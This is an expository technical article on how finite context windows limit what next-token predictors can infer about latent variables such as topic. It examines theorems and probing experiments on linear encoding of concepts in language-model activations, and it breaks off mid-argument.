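# Finite context windows and the recovery of latent variables by next-token predictors

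## What a next-token predictor sees and what it has to infer

A next-token predictor takes a stretch of text as input and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training on this one task. The text they train on has causes that do not appear in it as words, such as the topic of an article, the skill of its author, or the board position behind a list of chess moves. Statisticians call these unobserved causes latent variables.

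Researchers have proved several theorems in which a well-trained predictor represents latent variables linearly in its internal activations. Many of the proofs assume that the text the predictor sees determines these variables exactly or almost exactly. Real text often doesn't, because the predictor reads a finite window, and the words that would identify the variables may lie outside that window or may never have been written. How much the predictor can recover in that case, and how much of the theorems still holds, depends partly on probability theory and partly on how trained networks behave.

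### Tokens, windows and the best possible prediction

A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of all tokens. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens for large models.

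The context window is the stretch of preceding tokens that the predictor can read when it predicts the next one. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, contrasts this "working memory" with the much larger body of text used in training. Windows have become very long. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 may be input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, and at that rate a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages.

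Most documents fit entirely within a window of that size, but long conversations and the working logs of software agents can outgrow it. A chat interface may then use a rolling window, which Anthropic describes as dropping the oldest text first. Alternatively, a summary may replace the earlier conversation, which Anthropic calls compaction, and whatever the summary omits is lost. Early in a document, the predictor also has little of its text to go on, however large the window is. When it predicts the tenth token, it has only the first nine.

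Inside the model, a neural network turns the tokens in the window into a list of numbers, the activation vector. Networks compute such vectors at every layer, and the last of them feeds the output layer, which holds one weight vector for each token in the vocabulary. Write f(x) for the final activation vector after context x, and g(y) for the weight vector of token y. The score of y is the inner product f(x) · g(y): multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

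p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum over all tokens y′ of exp(f(x) · g(y′)))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory of linear encoding on this formula. The formula suits such a theory because the denominator cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that ratio is f(x) · (g(y) − g(y′)), a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation vector.

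Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for each token of the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. With logarithms to base 2, a token that had probability one half costs one bit, and a token that had probability one in a thousand costs about ten. The expected loss splits into two parts, by a standard identity that Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, proves in a few lines:

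expected loss = H(next | context) + average KL(true probabilities ‖ predicted probabilities)

The first part, the conditional entropy, measures the uncertainty about the next token that remains even when the context and the true probabilities are known. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. So the loss cannot fall below the conditional entropy, and it reaches that minimum only if the predictor outputs the true next-token probabilities given its context, which makes it the Bayes-optimal predictor.

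Catt states every result for a declared set of information, and a different set gives a different limit. The true conditional probabilities are relative to that set, so shortening the window changes them, along with the optimal predictor and its lowest achievable loss. A predictor can be perfect for its window and still do worse than one with a longer window.

Trained models only approximate this ideal. Liu and colleagues assume, as is usual in such work, that there is enough data, that the network is expressive enough and that optimisation succeeds. These assumptions work well in at least one setting. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on artificial documents with known topics. The loss fell to the Bayes-optimal level once the training tokens far outnumbered the parameters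 of the process that generated the documents.

### How the latent enters the prediction

Kong and colleagues give the example of a story that begins in a nearby bar, where the narrator meets friends after a long time and they order a … The next word should be "beer" or "cocktail", but a predictor that reads only the last few words doesn't see "bar" and could plausibly predict "three-course menu". One can describe this as a long-range dependence between "bar" and "beer", or suppose that the document has a latent context, something like "friends in a bar", that raises the probability of certain words throughout. Kong and colleagues do the latter, as did Xie, Liang and colleagues in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their account, each training document has a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography, in which a name leads to a nationality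 and then an occupation, and a model must infer the concept to continue the document coherently.

Write Z for the latent variable and c for a value that it may take. The laws of probability allow one to predict the next token by going through every possible value:

p(next | context) = sum over c of p(next | c, context) × p(c | context)

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each possible value of the latent given the tokens in the window. By Bayes' rule, p(c | context) is proportional to p(context | c) × p(c), the probability of those tokens given the value c times the prior probability of c. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the posterior "infer latent" and the other factor in the sum "condition on the latent".

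Now suppose that the next token depends on the context only through the latent, so that anyone who knew c could throw the context away. The formula becomes

p(next | context) = sum over c of p(next | c) × p(c | context)

and the context bears on the prediction through the posterior and in no other way. To take invented numbers, let the window leave a probability of 0.7 that the friends are in a bar and 0.3 that they are in a restaurant, and let "beer" come next with probability 0.2 in a bar and 0.05 in a restaurant. The Bayes-optimal probability of "beer" is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.155. At no point does the calculation choose between bar and restaurant.

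Liu and colleagues work with this shorter formula. It is too simple to describe ordinary text if c means only the topic. After "Yesterday, the weather", the next word is very probably "was" whatever the document is about, so Kong and colleagues give their model two parts, a universal one that responds to the last few tokens and another that varies from document to document. Xie and colleagues' formula also keeps the context in both factors. The shorter formula can still work if c includes the recent words or the grammatical state of the sentence. Otherwise the predictor needs both the posterior and the recent words.

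A simple source of text satisfies the assumption exactly. A writer tosses a fair coin to choose between topic 1 and topic 2, then fills the document with independent draws from a two-word vocabulary, a and b. Under topic 1, each draw gives a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. Under topic 2, each draw gives a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6. The reader knows all of this except how the coin landed.

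Uncertainty about the latent variable increases prediction loss, and Cagnetta and Christensen calculate by how much for models of this type, with any number of topics and words. An oracle that knew the topic would still have some loss because the words themselves are random. The Bayes-optimal predictor's loss is higher than the oracle's by the average divergence between the word probabilities of the actual topic and those of its own mixture over topics. Training cannot remove this extra loss, because the missing information is not in the window.

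### Two meanings of "identify"

For a given document, the context identifies the latent c if the posterior over c, given the tokens in the context, is concentrated on a single value. If the posterior is still spread over several values, the context identifies the latent only partially.

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes the statistical problem of identifiability as whether one could, in principle, recover a model's parameters from exact knowledge of the distribution of everything observable. Sometimes this is impossible. The paper cites a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations that has fourteen parameters, but the family of distributions it can produce has only thirteen dimensions, so even unlimited data cannot determine the parameters. Models with discrete latent variables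 always have a milder ambiguity, because swapping the names of the hidden classes changes nothing observable.

The two questions can have opposite answers for the same source. In *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012) consider a corpus in which each document has one topic and consists of independent draws from that topic's word distribution. They recover every topic's word distribution from the frequencies of word pairs and triples, so three-word documents are long enough, provided that every topic occurs and the topics' word distributions are linearly independent. Pairs alone are not enough in general. The two-topic source meets these conditions, so a large enough corpus of three-word documents determines the values 0.6 and 0.4, up to swapping the names "topic 1" and "topic 2". But either topic can produce any three-word string,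 so the topic of each individual document remains uncertain.

How a finite window affects what a predictor can recover is part of the first question, which remains open even if the predictor knows the statistical model perfectly. Papers do not always separate the two questions. For example, Liu and colleagues call their theorem an identifiability result, but it includes a condition on how nearly the context and the next token together determine the latent's value.

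### Doubt that stays and doubt that the window adds

The conditional entropy H(Z | window) measures the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing the window. It is the entropy of the posterior, averaged over the windows that the source produces. It is zero if the window always determines the latent, and one bit if two values always remain equally likely. *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) uses the same quantity for an observer who has the correct model of a machine and must infer its hidden state from the symbols it emits. The observer's average uncertainty after L symbols is H(Z | window) for a window of length L, with the current state as the latent.

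Suppose that the document began before the window did. Its full history then consists of the tokens in the window and the dropped tokens before them, and the doubt splits exactly:

H(Z | window) = H(Z | full history) + I(Z ; dropped tokens | window)

The last term is a conditional mutual information, defined as the average amount by which the dropped tokens would reduce the uncertainty of a reader who has already seen the window.

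A longer context window over the same history cannot reduce the first term on the right. A speaker's intent or tone may shape a sentence without showing in its words, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a reader with the complete text then learns no more about it than a reader with half. The term can still fall as the document goes on, because the history grows.

The second term, the truncation loss, is the information about the latent that the dropped tokens hold and the window does not. If the word "bar" has been dropped but the window still mentions the barman and an unpaid tab, the truncation loss is small. Averaged over documents, the loss is never negative, but in a particular document the early words may have pointed to the wrong topic, in which case dropping them improves the inference.

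Catt derives the same split with the next observation in place of the latent, and shows that a forecaster with a finite window loses exactly the information about the future that the discarded past holds and the window lacks. If the next token depends on the past only through Z, this loss is at most the truncation loss for Z, and it can be far smaller. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) compares the best predictor that uses only the latest ℓ observations with an optimal one that has the entire past. The windowed predictor's average excess error is at most I/ℓ, where I is the mutual information between past and future, and I is at most log n for a source with n hidden states. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a window holds what one would want to know about the latent. Sharan and colleagues make a similar point about natural language, where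 no single short passage conveys the main message of a story, and they suggest that average prediction error may be the wrong measure there.

### Linear encoding and linear probes

A model's activations encode a quantity linearly if the quantity equals a weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates plus a constant. To test for this, researchers run a trained model over texts for which they know the value of some latent variable, record the activations, and fit a linear classifier or regression, called a linear probe, that predicts the value from them. The probe's score on new texts is the usual evidence that the model "represents" the latent variable. Liu and colleagues mention the probability that the output language is French, whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates.

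The activation vector that such a probe reads is a function of the tokens in the window. It can encode the posterior over the latent variable exactly, and the theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns the logarithms of these posterior probabilities. But the activation can track the latent's actual value only as far as the tokens in the window determine it, which limits how well any probe can recover that value, however good the model is.

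Four steps thus separate a text with a hidden cause from a researcher's reading of that cause. First, truncating the text to fit the context window can remove evidence. Second, the posterior given the window may remain spread over several values. Third, how much of that posterior the activation encodes depends on what training for prediction forces the network to keep. Fourth, a linear probe has to recover the cause from the activation.

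## Theorems that promise linear encoding, and what they assume about the context

According to several theorems, a network trained on next-token prediction must linearly encode the latent variables behind a text, or the probabilities of those variables, in its activation vector. The papers call these variables concepts. The proofs rest on different assumptions about the context, and some are easy to miss because they appear only in a corollary or as a condition on the next token.

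### Concepts that the next token reveals

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, treat every concept as a yes-or-no variable. In their example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes the concept of royalty but leaves gender open until the next token, "king" or "queen". A concept is "core" to a context if it has the same value in every combination of concepts that could have produced that context. All other concepts count as unknown.

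A concept has a linear representation, in their sense, if changing only that concept always moves the vector in the same direction. If g gives a word's output weight vector, g("king") − g("queen") should then be parallel to g("man") − g("woman").

Liu and colleagues later contrasted their own work with this paper, which they describe as requiring an invertible map from the latents to the context and the next token. Jiang and colleagues do assume an invertible map, but from the concepts to the next token alone. Each combination of concepts leads to a different token, so anyone who saw the token could identify every concept. Jiang and colleagues do not assume that the context also determines the concepts, and describe it as holding only "partial information". The context and token together determine the concepts only because the token is sufficient by itself.

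This is a strong assumption about a single token, since a word such as "was" can occur in a document on any topic. Jiang and colleagues make it for simplicity and note that it may fail in real language models.

Their first theorem concerns contexts that don't determine a concept's value. Suppose that in every such context for gender, the model's odds of "king" against "queen" and of "man" against "woman" both equal the overall odds of the gender concept. This holds if the concepts are independent of one another. The logarithm of the odds for "king" against "queen" is f(x) · (g("king") − g("queen")), and the same formula applies to "man" and "woman", so the two difference vectors have the same inner product with the activation f(x) of every such context. They can therefore differ only by a vector orthogonal to all of these activations.

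The second theorem replaces the assumption about odds with the assumption that the context fixes the concept, so every token that contradicts the concept should have probability zero. The softmax can't produce an exact zero, so training keeps pushing the inner products towards infinity. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the step-by-step lowering of the loss, then turns all the difference vectors for a concept towards a common direction. If the activations are trained at the same time, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, the activations of contexts with and without the concept also come to differ in that direction. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem, in which each context fixes only one concept.

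In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors was at least 0.97, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The similarities were lower in the language model LLaMA-2, but contexts that differed in a concept still aligned better with word pairs for that concept than with word pairs for other concepts.

The model leaves out evidence that accumulates gradually. In the two-topic source from the previous section, the word a has probability 0.6 under topic 1 and 0.4 under topic 2. Either topic can produce any string, so the topic is never core to a context. Jiang and colleagues let only core concepts affect the prediction, so the probability of topic 1 would still be one half after a hundred a's in a row.

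### From Bayes' rule to a linear formula

Liu and colleagues allow evidence of every strength. Let c now stand for a whole combination of values, one for each concept, and suppose as before that the next token y depends on the context x only through c. For any c that is possible given x and y, Bayes' rule yields

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y)

The left side doesn't contain c. The right side therefore has the same value for every possible c, and any weighted average of it over c still equals log p(y | x). Liu and colleagues take the average with the weights p(c | y), the probabilities of the combinations for someone who sees only the token:

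log p(y | x) = (sum over c of p(c | y) × log p(c | x)) + b(y) − h(x, y)

Here b(y) is the average of log p(y | c), and h(x, y) is the average of log p(c | x, y). The weights don't depend on the context, so the first term is a fixed weighted sum of log-posteriors.

In the trained model, subtracting the equation for a reference token y0 cancels the softmax denominator, as before:

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y0)) = (sum over c of [p(c | y) − p(c | y0)] × log p(c | x)) + b(y) − b(y0) − [h(x, y) − h(x, y0)]

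Each equation of this kind gives one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. An activation vector with d coordinates takes d such equations to solve for, and they must not repeat one another. The diversity condition provides them. It requires d + 1 tokens for which the d differences between their weight vectors and that of y0 are linearly independent. Liu and colleagues call the condition mild, because weights that start out random and change by random training steps have practically no chance of violating it. Solving the equations gives their Theorem 3.1:

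activation = A [log p(c | x)] + b − remainder

The bracket is the list of log-posteriors of all combinations, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. So far the formula is exact, however much uncertainty the context leaves, as long as no combination has probability zero. Any departure from linearity comes from the remainder, which varies with the context.

Even with no remainder, the activation would not in general determine the whole posterior. The matrix has one column for every combination, and 27 yes-or-no concepts make about 134 million combinations, while the activation vector of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model has only 4,096 coordinates. Liu and colleagues call the transformation invertible in the conference abstract, but in the full text they claim only that it is linear.

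The matrix also merges combinations that predict the same tokens. If two combinations give every token the same probability, then p(c | y) for one is a fixed multiple of p(c | y) for the other, and only a fixed mixture of their log-posteriors reaches the activation. Keeping them apart would not lower the training loss. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) defines what a predictor must keep as a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of the context that determines the next-token probabilities. Hong adds that for a model with a finite window, the summary need only be sufficient relative to that window.

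### When the remainder vanishes

Liu and colleagues measure uncertainty about the concepts with an error term ε, which is 1 minus the posterior probability of the most likely combination of concepts given the context and the next token. If ε is zero, the context and next token together determine every concept.

One might expect h(x, y) to vanish as ε does, but it doesn't. The likeliest combination has a probability near 1, and its logarithm is near zero. The other combinations have probabilities of ε or less, and their logarithms run off towards minus infinity as ε shrinks. They still count, because h weights them by p(c | y), and a single token usually leaves many combinations possible. What can vanish is the difference between h for one token and h for another, which is all that enters the remainder. For this difference Liu and colleagues derive an approximate bound:

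|h(x, y) − h(x, y0)| ≲ 2 × TV × |log ε| + δ

TV is the total variation distance between p(c | y) and p(c | y0), half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 0 if the two distributions agree and 1 if they don't overlap. The total-variation condition requires TV to shrink faster than 1/|log ε|, so that TV · |log ε| goes to zero. The coverage condition requires that replacing y with y0 as the next token changes any log p(c | x, y) by at most δ, which must also go to zero. Liu and colleagues defend these conditions by arguing that a token typically comes from a few concepts while each concept can produce many tokens, so one token only slightly changes the probabilities of the whole combination of concepts. They admit that the total-variation condition is hard to verify in practice.

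For a given source of text, p(c | y) doesn't involve the context, so TV stays the same as the context grows. In the two-topic source, the word a makes topic 1 60% likely and the word b makes it 40% likely, so TV is 0.2. As the context grows and ε falls, both the bound and the remainder get larger. The value of δ also can't fall below log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The limiting conditions therefore describe a sequence of different sources, in which single tokens reveal less and less about the concepts, rather than one source read through longer and longer windows.

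They also shrink the linear term, which they are meant to keep larger than the remainder. The weights in that term are p(c | y) − p(c | y0), the same differences that total variation adds up. If these differences are tiny, the linear term may be tiny too, so a small remainder does not prove that the linear term dominates.

Liu and colleagues state that the remainder disappears when ε is exactly zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. This reason covers only the one combination that is certain. Every other combination has probability zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so its term drops out only if p(c | y) gives it no weight. That requires a token that reveals every concept by itself, as in the model of Jiang and colleagues. In that special case, the next-token probabilities are the posterior, and the activation encodes the log-posterior linearly even for contexts that leave every combination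 possible.

### Why a direction for each concept needs a context without doubt

Theorem 3.1 concerns combinations of concepts, but researchers usually look for a single concept, such as the language of a text. Liu and colleagues extend the result to single concepts in two corollaries, which use a second error term, ε_x. This is 1 minus the posterior probability of the most likely combination given the context alone. Keeping ε_x small is more demanding because the next token cannot provide information missing from the context. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the gender is uncertain and ε_x may be about one half, even though the next token "queen" would settle the gender.

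Corollary 4.2 concerns concept directions. Take two contexts that differ in one concept only, such as a sentence and its French translation. By the theorem, their activations differ by A times the change in the log-posteriors of all combinations. To isolate the contribution of language, one has to split the posterior of each combination into a product:

p(combination | x) ≈ p(language | x) × p(all other concepts | x)

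The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the part for the other concepts cancels between the two contexts. The remainder depends only on language. For a yes-or-no concept, the remainder is a multiple of one fixed vector, which is that concept's direction.

In general the posterior doesn't factor like this, because uncertainty about one variable can be correlated with uncertainty about another. A glowing review may be sincere and positive or sarcastic and negative, so knowing whether it is sincere also tells you whether it is positive. If nearly all the probability is on one combination, little uncertainty is left to be correlated. Liu and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the product goes to zero as ε_x does.

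That proof leaves a gap. The divergence weights each combination by its probability, so rare combinations hardly count, but the activation formula contains the logarithm of every combination's probability. Suppose that a review is sarcastic and negative with probability one in a thousand, and that the mixed cases are far rarer still. Multiplying the separate probabilities of "sarcastic" and "negative" then gives about one in a million. The two logarithms differ by about 6.9, and the difference grows as the context makes the concepts more certain. Concentration alone therefore doesn't guarantee the split. The concepts must also be close to independent given the context, even for unlikely combinations. If they are exactly independent given the context, the split is exact without any concentration.

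Under Corollary 4.3, a linear classifier can tell the two contexts apart as ε_x goes to zero, and its output follows the log-probability of the concept. This requires the context to reveal the concept. In the two-topic source, the document "a b b" has probability 0.4 of being about topic 1, and both topics produce it regularly. Two copies of it, one from each topic, have identical activations, so even a nonlinear classifier cannot separate them.

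*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same group, moves this requirement into the theorem itself. It expresses the activation as a linear function of the log-posteriors of the separate concepts, so 27 yes-or-no concepts need only 54 columns. In return, it assumes that the conditional entropy H(z | x) goes to zero, where z is the combination of all concepts and x is the context. The paper calls this assumption informational sufficiency. The total-variation condition now uses this entropy, with 1 − e^(−H) in place of ε. The substitution makes sense because a distribution with entropy H, in nats, always has some value with probability at least e^(−H).

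The paper presents the assumption as a mild relaxation of a standard one in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover hidden causes from data. Researchers there often assume that the observations determine the latents exactly, which makes the entropy zero. Even the relaxed assumption is strong for text. The entropy of the combination is at least that of any one concept in it, so H(z | x) is at least one bit if the text leaves two values of a single concept, such as a speaker's intent, equally likely.

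### What the experiments test

Liu and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with three yes-or-no latents, each of which influences the next. A random relabelling of the eight possible combinations turns the latents into three observed bits, so eight relabellings give 24 bits to choose from. A small network learned to predict a hidden bit from the others. A linear classifier then predicted the latents from the network's features, and its accuracy rose as the network observed more bits.

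This is the only experiment in the paper that deliberately varies how much the context reveals about the latents. The result agrees with the theorem, but it would also agree with much weaker claims, because extra bits help any method of guessing the latents. Liu and colleagues don't compare the classifier with the best possible guess from the same bits, so a low score with few bits could mean either that the bits lacked the information or that the network had it and encoded it non-linearly. In a second simulation, with four to eight latents and various patterns of dependence, they chose enough observed bits to nearly determine the latents, so it doesn't test contexts that leave the latents uncertain.

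For trained language models they turned to what the paper calls 27 counterfactual pairs. These are really 27 concepts, each with between 4 and 228 pairs of single words:

| Concept | Example | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| verb to past tense | accept, accepted | 50 |
| male to female | actor, actress | 52 |
| country to capital | Austria, Vienna | 158 |
| German to Spanish | Arbeit, trabajo | 228 |
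| pronoun to possessive | he, his | 4 |

For each concept, Liu and colleagues computed the difference between the activations of the two words in a pair and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of word apart. They scaled all the vectors to length one and took the inner product of every difference vector with every classifier's weights. According to Corollary 4.3, the inner product should be close to 1 when the difference vector and the classifier belong to the same concept, and lower otherwise. They found this pattern in the Pythia and Llama-2 models, and later in Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

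They first used the same word pairs for the directions and the classifiers, which can inflate the agreement. They then repeated the test using half of the pairs for the directions and the other half for the classifiers, and compared the results with those from classifiers trained on shuffled labels to rule out a chance alignment. The pattern held, both in this test and for eight new concepts, including positive against negative ("good", "bad") and true against false ("authentic", "fake"). In a separate check on Pythia models, classifiers scored well on unseen pairs for most concepts, but scores for pronouns, which had only four pairs, were poor and unstable.

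These results are good evidence that trained models have linear directions for plainly visible concepts. They can't show what happens when a concept is in doubt, because the words were chosen to display it. For example, "trabajo" is clearly Spanish rather than German. The concept's posterior is therefore close to 0 or 1 in every example. A test of partial identification would need contexts where the posterior is known to be, say, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. One could then check whether the activation moves along the concept's direction in step with the log odds.

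The pairs don't meet the corollaries' condition, which covers all concepts at once. A single word such as "Vienna" shows that a capital is meant, but not the topic, the tone or the author's purpose. When Liu and colleagues estimated a stand-in for ε from the 27 classifiers, even its fifth percentile was 0.747, while the theorem requires a value near zero. So the directions appear although the context determines very little. Perhaps they don't require the whole combination of concepts to be determined, or perhaps they arise for a reason outside the theorem. For example, the reason could be geometric. If two groups of points are about equally spread out in all directions, the best linear classifier points along the difference between their averages, whatever produced the points.

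*Concept Component Analysis* introduces a method that extracts concepts from activations without labels, and tests it on the same 27 concepts. The method's score is the correlation between its outputs and those of linear classifiers trained on the word pairs. The best variant's correlations are roughly 0.7 to 0.8, higher than those of the older methods in the comparison. But the word pairs again leave little doubt about the concept, so the scores don't test informational sufficiency.

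### Linear access to the posterior, not to the topic

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, promise something more modest and need much less from the context. Their method isn't next-token prediction but contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell matching pairs from random ones. They cut documents in half and train the model to judge whether two halves come from the same document. For a first half x and a second half l, the ideal model's odds that they belong together are

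odds(x, l) = p(x, l) / (p(x) × p(l))

Suppose that each document has one topic and that its two halves are independent given the topic. Bayes' rule then turns the odds into

odds(x, l) = (sum over topics k of p(k | x) × p(l | k)) / p(l)

For a fixed l, this is a weighted sum of the topic posteriors p(k | x). Tosh and colleagues therefore choose a set of fixed second halves, which they call landmark documents, and represent any text x by the list of its odds when paired with each one. If the landmarks are varied enough, a linear map recovers the exact posterior from this list.

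In the two-topic source, a single landmark, the word "a", is enough. The odds are (0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p)) / 0.5, or 0.8 + 0.4 × p, where p is the probability of topic 1 given x. For the text "a b b", the odds are 0.96. Subtracting 0.8 and dividing by 0.4 gives p = 0.4, the exact posterior. The linear map therefore gives the probability of each topic, but nothing could identify the document's actual topic from this text.

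This argument does not require the posterior to be concentrated, so it holds for a text x of any length. A longer text has a more concentrated posterior, which makes the topic easier to guess but does not make the linear access more exact.

The length of the landmarks does matter, partly for numerical reasons. If topic 1 produced the word a with probability 0.51 and topic 2 with probability 0.49, the odds would be 0.98 + 0.04 × p. The read-out would then divide by 0.04 instead of 0.4, which would magnify any error in the learned odds ten times as much. Longer landmarks differ more between topics. Tosh and colleagues work this out for topics with anchor words, which are words that occur under only one topic. If every topic gives its anchor word a probability of at least one in a hundred, a landmark of a hundred words has at least a 63% chance of containing its topic's anchor word. With a moderate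 number of randomly chosen landmarks, small errors in training then cause only small errors in the recovered posterior.

The other reason appears when documents mix several topics in varying proportions. The posterior is then a distribution over all possible proportions, which no finite list of numbers can fully describe. The probability of a landmark with m words is a polynomial of degree m in the topic proportions, because each word contributes one factor. With anchor words, landmarks of up to m words give linear access to the posterior average of every polynomial up to degree m. One-word landmarks give the expected share of each topic. Two-word landmarks add the expected squares and products of the shares, so one can calculate how uncertain the shares are. For 20 topics, this takes 231 landmarks.

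*Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (2020) illustrates an error bound with the shortest possible documents, which have two tokens, one in each half. The topics have separate vocabularies, so a token identifies the topic that produced it but gives little information about the document's mixture of topics. With ten topics and all mixtures equally likely beforehand, observing one token raises the expected share of its topic from 0.10 to only about 0.18.

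Tosh and colleagues also simulated single-topic documents of about 30 words, with 20 topics and a vocabulary of 5,000. They measured how often the most likely topic under the recovered posterior was the true one. Accuracy was high when the topics had distinct vocabularies and fell as the topics became more alike. Larger networks and more training data restored some of the lost accuracy, so at least that part of the loss came from imperfect learning rather than from documents too short to identify their topics.

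The exact result depends on representing a text by odds. For their main experiments on news articles, Tosh and colleagues trained a model whose inner products match the logarithm of the odds, and they used its activation vector directly. This vector is approximately linear in the posterior only where the odds are close to 1. A softmax next-token predictor has the same logarithm between its activations and its probabilities.

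## What the output layer encodes when the context leaves doubt

In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the final activation is a linear function of the log-posterior minus a remainder. This remainder may not be small when the context leaves the latent variable in doubt. Working out directly what the output layer encodes shows how large the remainder gets.

### From posterior to activation

Suppose again that the next token y depends on the context x only through the latent c. Its Bayes-optimal probability p(y | x) is then an average of the fixed numbers p(y | c), weighted by the posterior, and so it is linear in the posterior. The next step is a logarithm. Measured against a reference token y0, the logit of y is

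logit(y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y0 | x)

This logit is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Under the diversity condition, the activation is also a fixed linear function of the logits.

The final activation is therefore linear in logarithms of sums over the posterior. Even for a perfect predictor, it is generally not linear in either the posterior or the log-posterior. Whether it is closer to linear in the posterior or in the log-posterior depends on how much evidence a single token carries about the latent variable.

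### The two-topic source in numbers

In the two-topic source, the word *a* has probability 0.6 under topic 1 and 0.4 under topic 2. Let p be the posterior probability of topic 1. Then the probability of *a* is 0.4 + 0.2p, and its logit against *b* is log[(0.4 + 0.2p) / (0.6 − 0.2p)]. Without its remainder, the formula of Liu and colleagues gives 0.2 times the posterior log-odds, or 0.2 log[p / (1 − p)].

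| Posterior log-odds | p | True logit | 0.2 × log-odds | 0.8 × (p − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.185 | 0.2 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.307 | 0.4 | 0.305 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.390 | 0.8 | 0.386 |

At log-odds of 4, the log-posterior formula is off by a factor of two, while the straight line in the posterior p is off by about one per cent. The line is accurate because the probability q of the word a stays between 0.4 and 0.6, where log[q / (1 − q)] is almost exactly 4 × (q − 0.5), and q − 0.5 is linear in p, equal to 0.2 × (p − 0.5).

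If the words are much more informative about the topic, with a having probability 0.99 under topic 1 and 0.01 under topic 2, the log-posterior formula becomes 0.98 times the log-odds. The line that matches its slope at p = 0.5 becomes 3.92 × (p − 0.5).

| Posterior log-odds | True logit | 0.98 × log-odds | 3.92 × (p − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.98 | 0.906 |
| 2 | 1.929 | 1.96 | 1.493 |
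| 4 | 3.561 | 3.92 | 1.889 |
| 8 | 4.562 | 7.84 | 1.959 |

This time the logit follows the log-odds closely at first, then flattens out near 4.6, which is log(0.99/0.01). The first source has a similar ceiling at log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The predicted probability of a is an average of its probabilities under the two topics, so it must lie between them. The token's logit therefore can't exceed its log-likelihood ratio in magnitude, however certain the predictor is of the topic.

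When the posterior is close to 1, the output layer hardly distinguishes it from certainty. In the first source, a posterior of 0.982 gives a logit of 0.390, and certainty gives 0.405. Using 0.405 in the first case too would increase the network's loss by about 0.00003 nats per word, so training does very little to separate the two cases.

### Tokens that name the latent

The ceiling disappears if one word occurs only under topic 1 and another only under topic 2. The log-odds of the first word against the second then equal the posterior log-odds of topic 1 against topic 2 plus a constant, so the final activation encodes the posterior log-odds linearly, as in the model of Jiang and colleagues.

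Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, built a source with this property. It produces tokens in groups of three. One token shows the value, plus or minus, of a "parent" variable, and the other two show "children" that each copy the parent's value with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the vocabulary in use. The order is random, so the model sometimes has to predict a token before it has seen the parent.

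Suppose the vocabulary is the one with probability 0.9 and the first token is a child with the value plus. The log-odds that the parent is plus are log(0.9/0.1), or 2.197, which is also the logit of the parent's plus token against its minus token. The other child is plus with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the logit of its plus token against its minus token is 1.516. The same activation therefore gives the full log-odds for the parent when read through the parent's tokens, but a smaller value when read through the other child's tokens.

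Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 very small transformers, with 4,051 parameters each. For one vocabulary per model, they never trained the model to predict the parent after both children. The models still made approximately Bayesian predictions in that case. Their divergence from the exact probabilities was about ten times the overall average, but far below that of a random baseline. After the attention step, a coordinate carried the direction of the evidence, and the final normalisation turned it into an approximate posterior. When the researchers altered the internal representation, the predictions shifted together as Bayes' rule requires.

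Ordinary vocabularies lie between these cases. A word such as "was" gives almost no evidence about the topic, while a technical term may nearly identify it. The model has to predict both kinds of word from the final activation.

### The remainder under the theorem's conditions

Liu and colleagues keep the remainder small by relying on the total-variation condition, which requires TV × |log ε| to go to zero. The condition also shrinks the log-posterior term, and one can calculate how the two terms compare.

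Their proof splits the remainder into two sums. The total-variation condition is there to control the first:

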